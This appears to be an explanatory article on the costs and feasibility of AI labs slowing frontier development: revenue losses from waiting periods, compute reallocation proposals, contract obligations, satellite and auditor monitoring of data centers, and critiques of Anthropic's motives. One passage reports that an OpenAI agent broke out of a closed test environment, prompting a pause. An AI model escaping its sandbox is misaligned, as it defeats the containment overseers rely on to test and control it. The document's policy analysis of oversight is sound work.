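A 60-day wait would leave the lab about 12 days behind schedule, and a 90-day wait about 18 days. If Anthropic's revenue is growing by 10% a month, on course for $146 billion over the coming year, a 12-day delay would lower that total by about $5.5 billion. This is less than half of the $11.6 billion, and some of the loss would come later, because better research takes time to reach customers. The loss could be larger if customers moved to a rival during the delay and didn't return.

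Waiting sets the lab back further as AI gets better at research. If a new model made research ten times as fast instead of 2.5 times, the same 60-day wait would put the lab 48 days behind. The lab would therefore lose the most time when waiting did the most to slow AI's improvement of itself.

### Slowing research without idle chips

A lab could also slow down by moving chips from capabilities research to other work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs disclose how they divide their compute, that independent auditors check the figures, and that labs then cut the share for capabilities research. In an illustrative example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Most of the remaining chips go to safety filters and other research, and the idle share stays at 7%.

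This could raise a lab's income for a time. Serving customers costs Anthropic less than a fifth of its revenue, so extra chips for customers would earn far more than they cost as long as demand exceeded supply. But in the example, customers would get 2.7 times as much compute, and Anthropic would probably have to cut prices to sell it all. Later, it would lose customers to any rival that had kept improving its models at full speed.

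Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) by about a year. They think a year is too short to solve the safety problems, and want governments to use the time to prepare stronger rules.

### Which costs a lab could avoid

Some of Anthropic's contracts let it spend less. From early 2027, for example, it can end its SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. That would help in a slowdown of a year or more, but not in a 90-day wait, because Anthropic would have to keep paying during the notice period. But SpaceX could then use the chips for its own Grok models or rent them to another lab, so Anthropic's slowdown could give its competitors more compute.

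About three quarters of Anthropic's obligations are firm, so it couldn't fund a long pause just by cancelling contracts. A rule that applied to every lab would help more, because customers couldn't leave a lab that paused for one that kept going, and each lab would have less reason to order chips just to keep up. The labs would still have to pay their existing bills, and revenue might grow more slowly for all of them.

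According to Parekh, Amodei notes that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab that waits six weeks alone can lose much of its lead. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after one of its agents broke out of a closed test environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", Constantin reports.

Labs may not be able to make such an agreement by themselves. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on a method. Competition from China also limits how long US labs could wait without losing their lead. Amodei writes that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was closer than that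 in July.

### Large data centers are easier to watch

The building program could make an agreement to slow AI development easier to check. A campus that uses a gigawatt needs large power lines and cooling equipment, which are hard to hide. Epoch AI used satellite images of the cooling equipment to challenge Musk's claim about the size of Colossus 2. Inspectors could watch a few dozen such sites much more easily than thousands of small ones. Landlords, lenders and chip suppliers also have records from the contracts and know how much equipment has gone to each site.

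Satellite images can't show what the chips are doing. From outside, reinforcement learning looks much like serving customers. To check that a lab was observing a waiting period, inspectors would need to see which model the lab's researchers were using and for what. That is why Amodei wants independent evaluators inside the labs, and why Larsen and Dean want auditors to check how labs use their compute.

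Watching the five leading US labs wouldn't cover everything either, because they used well under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute a dangerous model would need. Concentrated compute would help most with overseeing the largest training runs, and less with smaller experiments that improve algorithms.

### Are the calls for pacing self-serving?

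In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. It was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself.

His criticism has some merit, since a rule that slows everyone can preserve the leader's position. But Amodei's legal framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so smaller rivals could catch up while Anthropic waited. It would also let outsiders block Anthropic's models. These terms are stricter than a company would need to accept if it only wanted good publicity. Suppliers also have an interest in whether development slows. Parekh reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's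 September proposal, and demand for Nvidia's chips could fall if development slowed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of competing at the frontier and setting an example for other labs. He argues that this encourages those labs both to copy Anthropic's safety practices, which he considers inadequate, and to race toward more powerful AI. He also finds that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage for safety and sometimes doesn't.

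### Would a lab with such debts stop?

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It also tells investors that it won't act only for their profit. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance shareholders' financial interests with those of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. The founders and an independent trust control the company, so ordinary shareholders would struggle to force a release.

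Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He concluded that Anthropic would accept evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would otherwise slow down only with the rest of the industry. A month later, Anthropic went further by announcing the 14-day wait and the delay to its next model. Its shares rose about 8% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors thought a short delay would threaten Anthropic's ability to pay its bills.

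Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a lab is slowing down. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* distinguishes delaying the next model from withdrawing one that customers already use, as the US government ordered Anthropic to do with its two most powerful models in June. A withdrawal is public and cuts revenue immediately, but a lab can delay an unreleased model, or end the delay if money runs short, without anyone outside noticing.

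OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September despite owing suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, so large commitments don't always prevent a lab from stopping. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has tried a long pause. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. For now, he considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

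Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and wants the labs to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the law would total 12 to 18 months. Both totals overstate the delay, because older models would keep helping with research during each wait.
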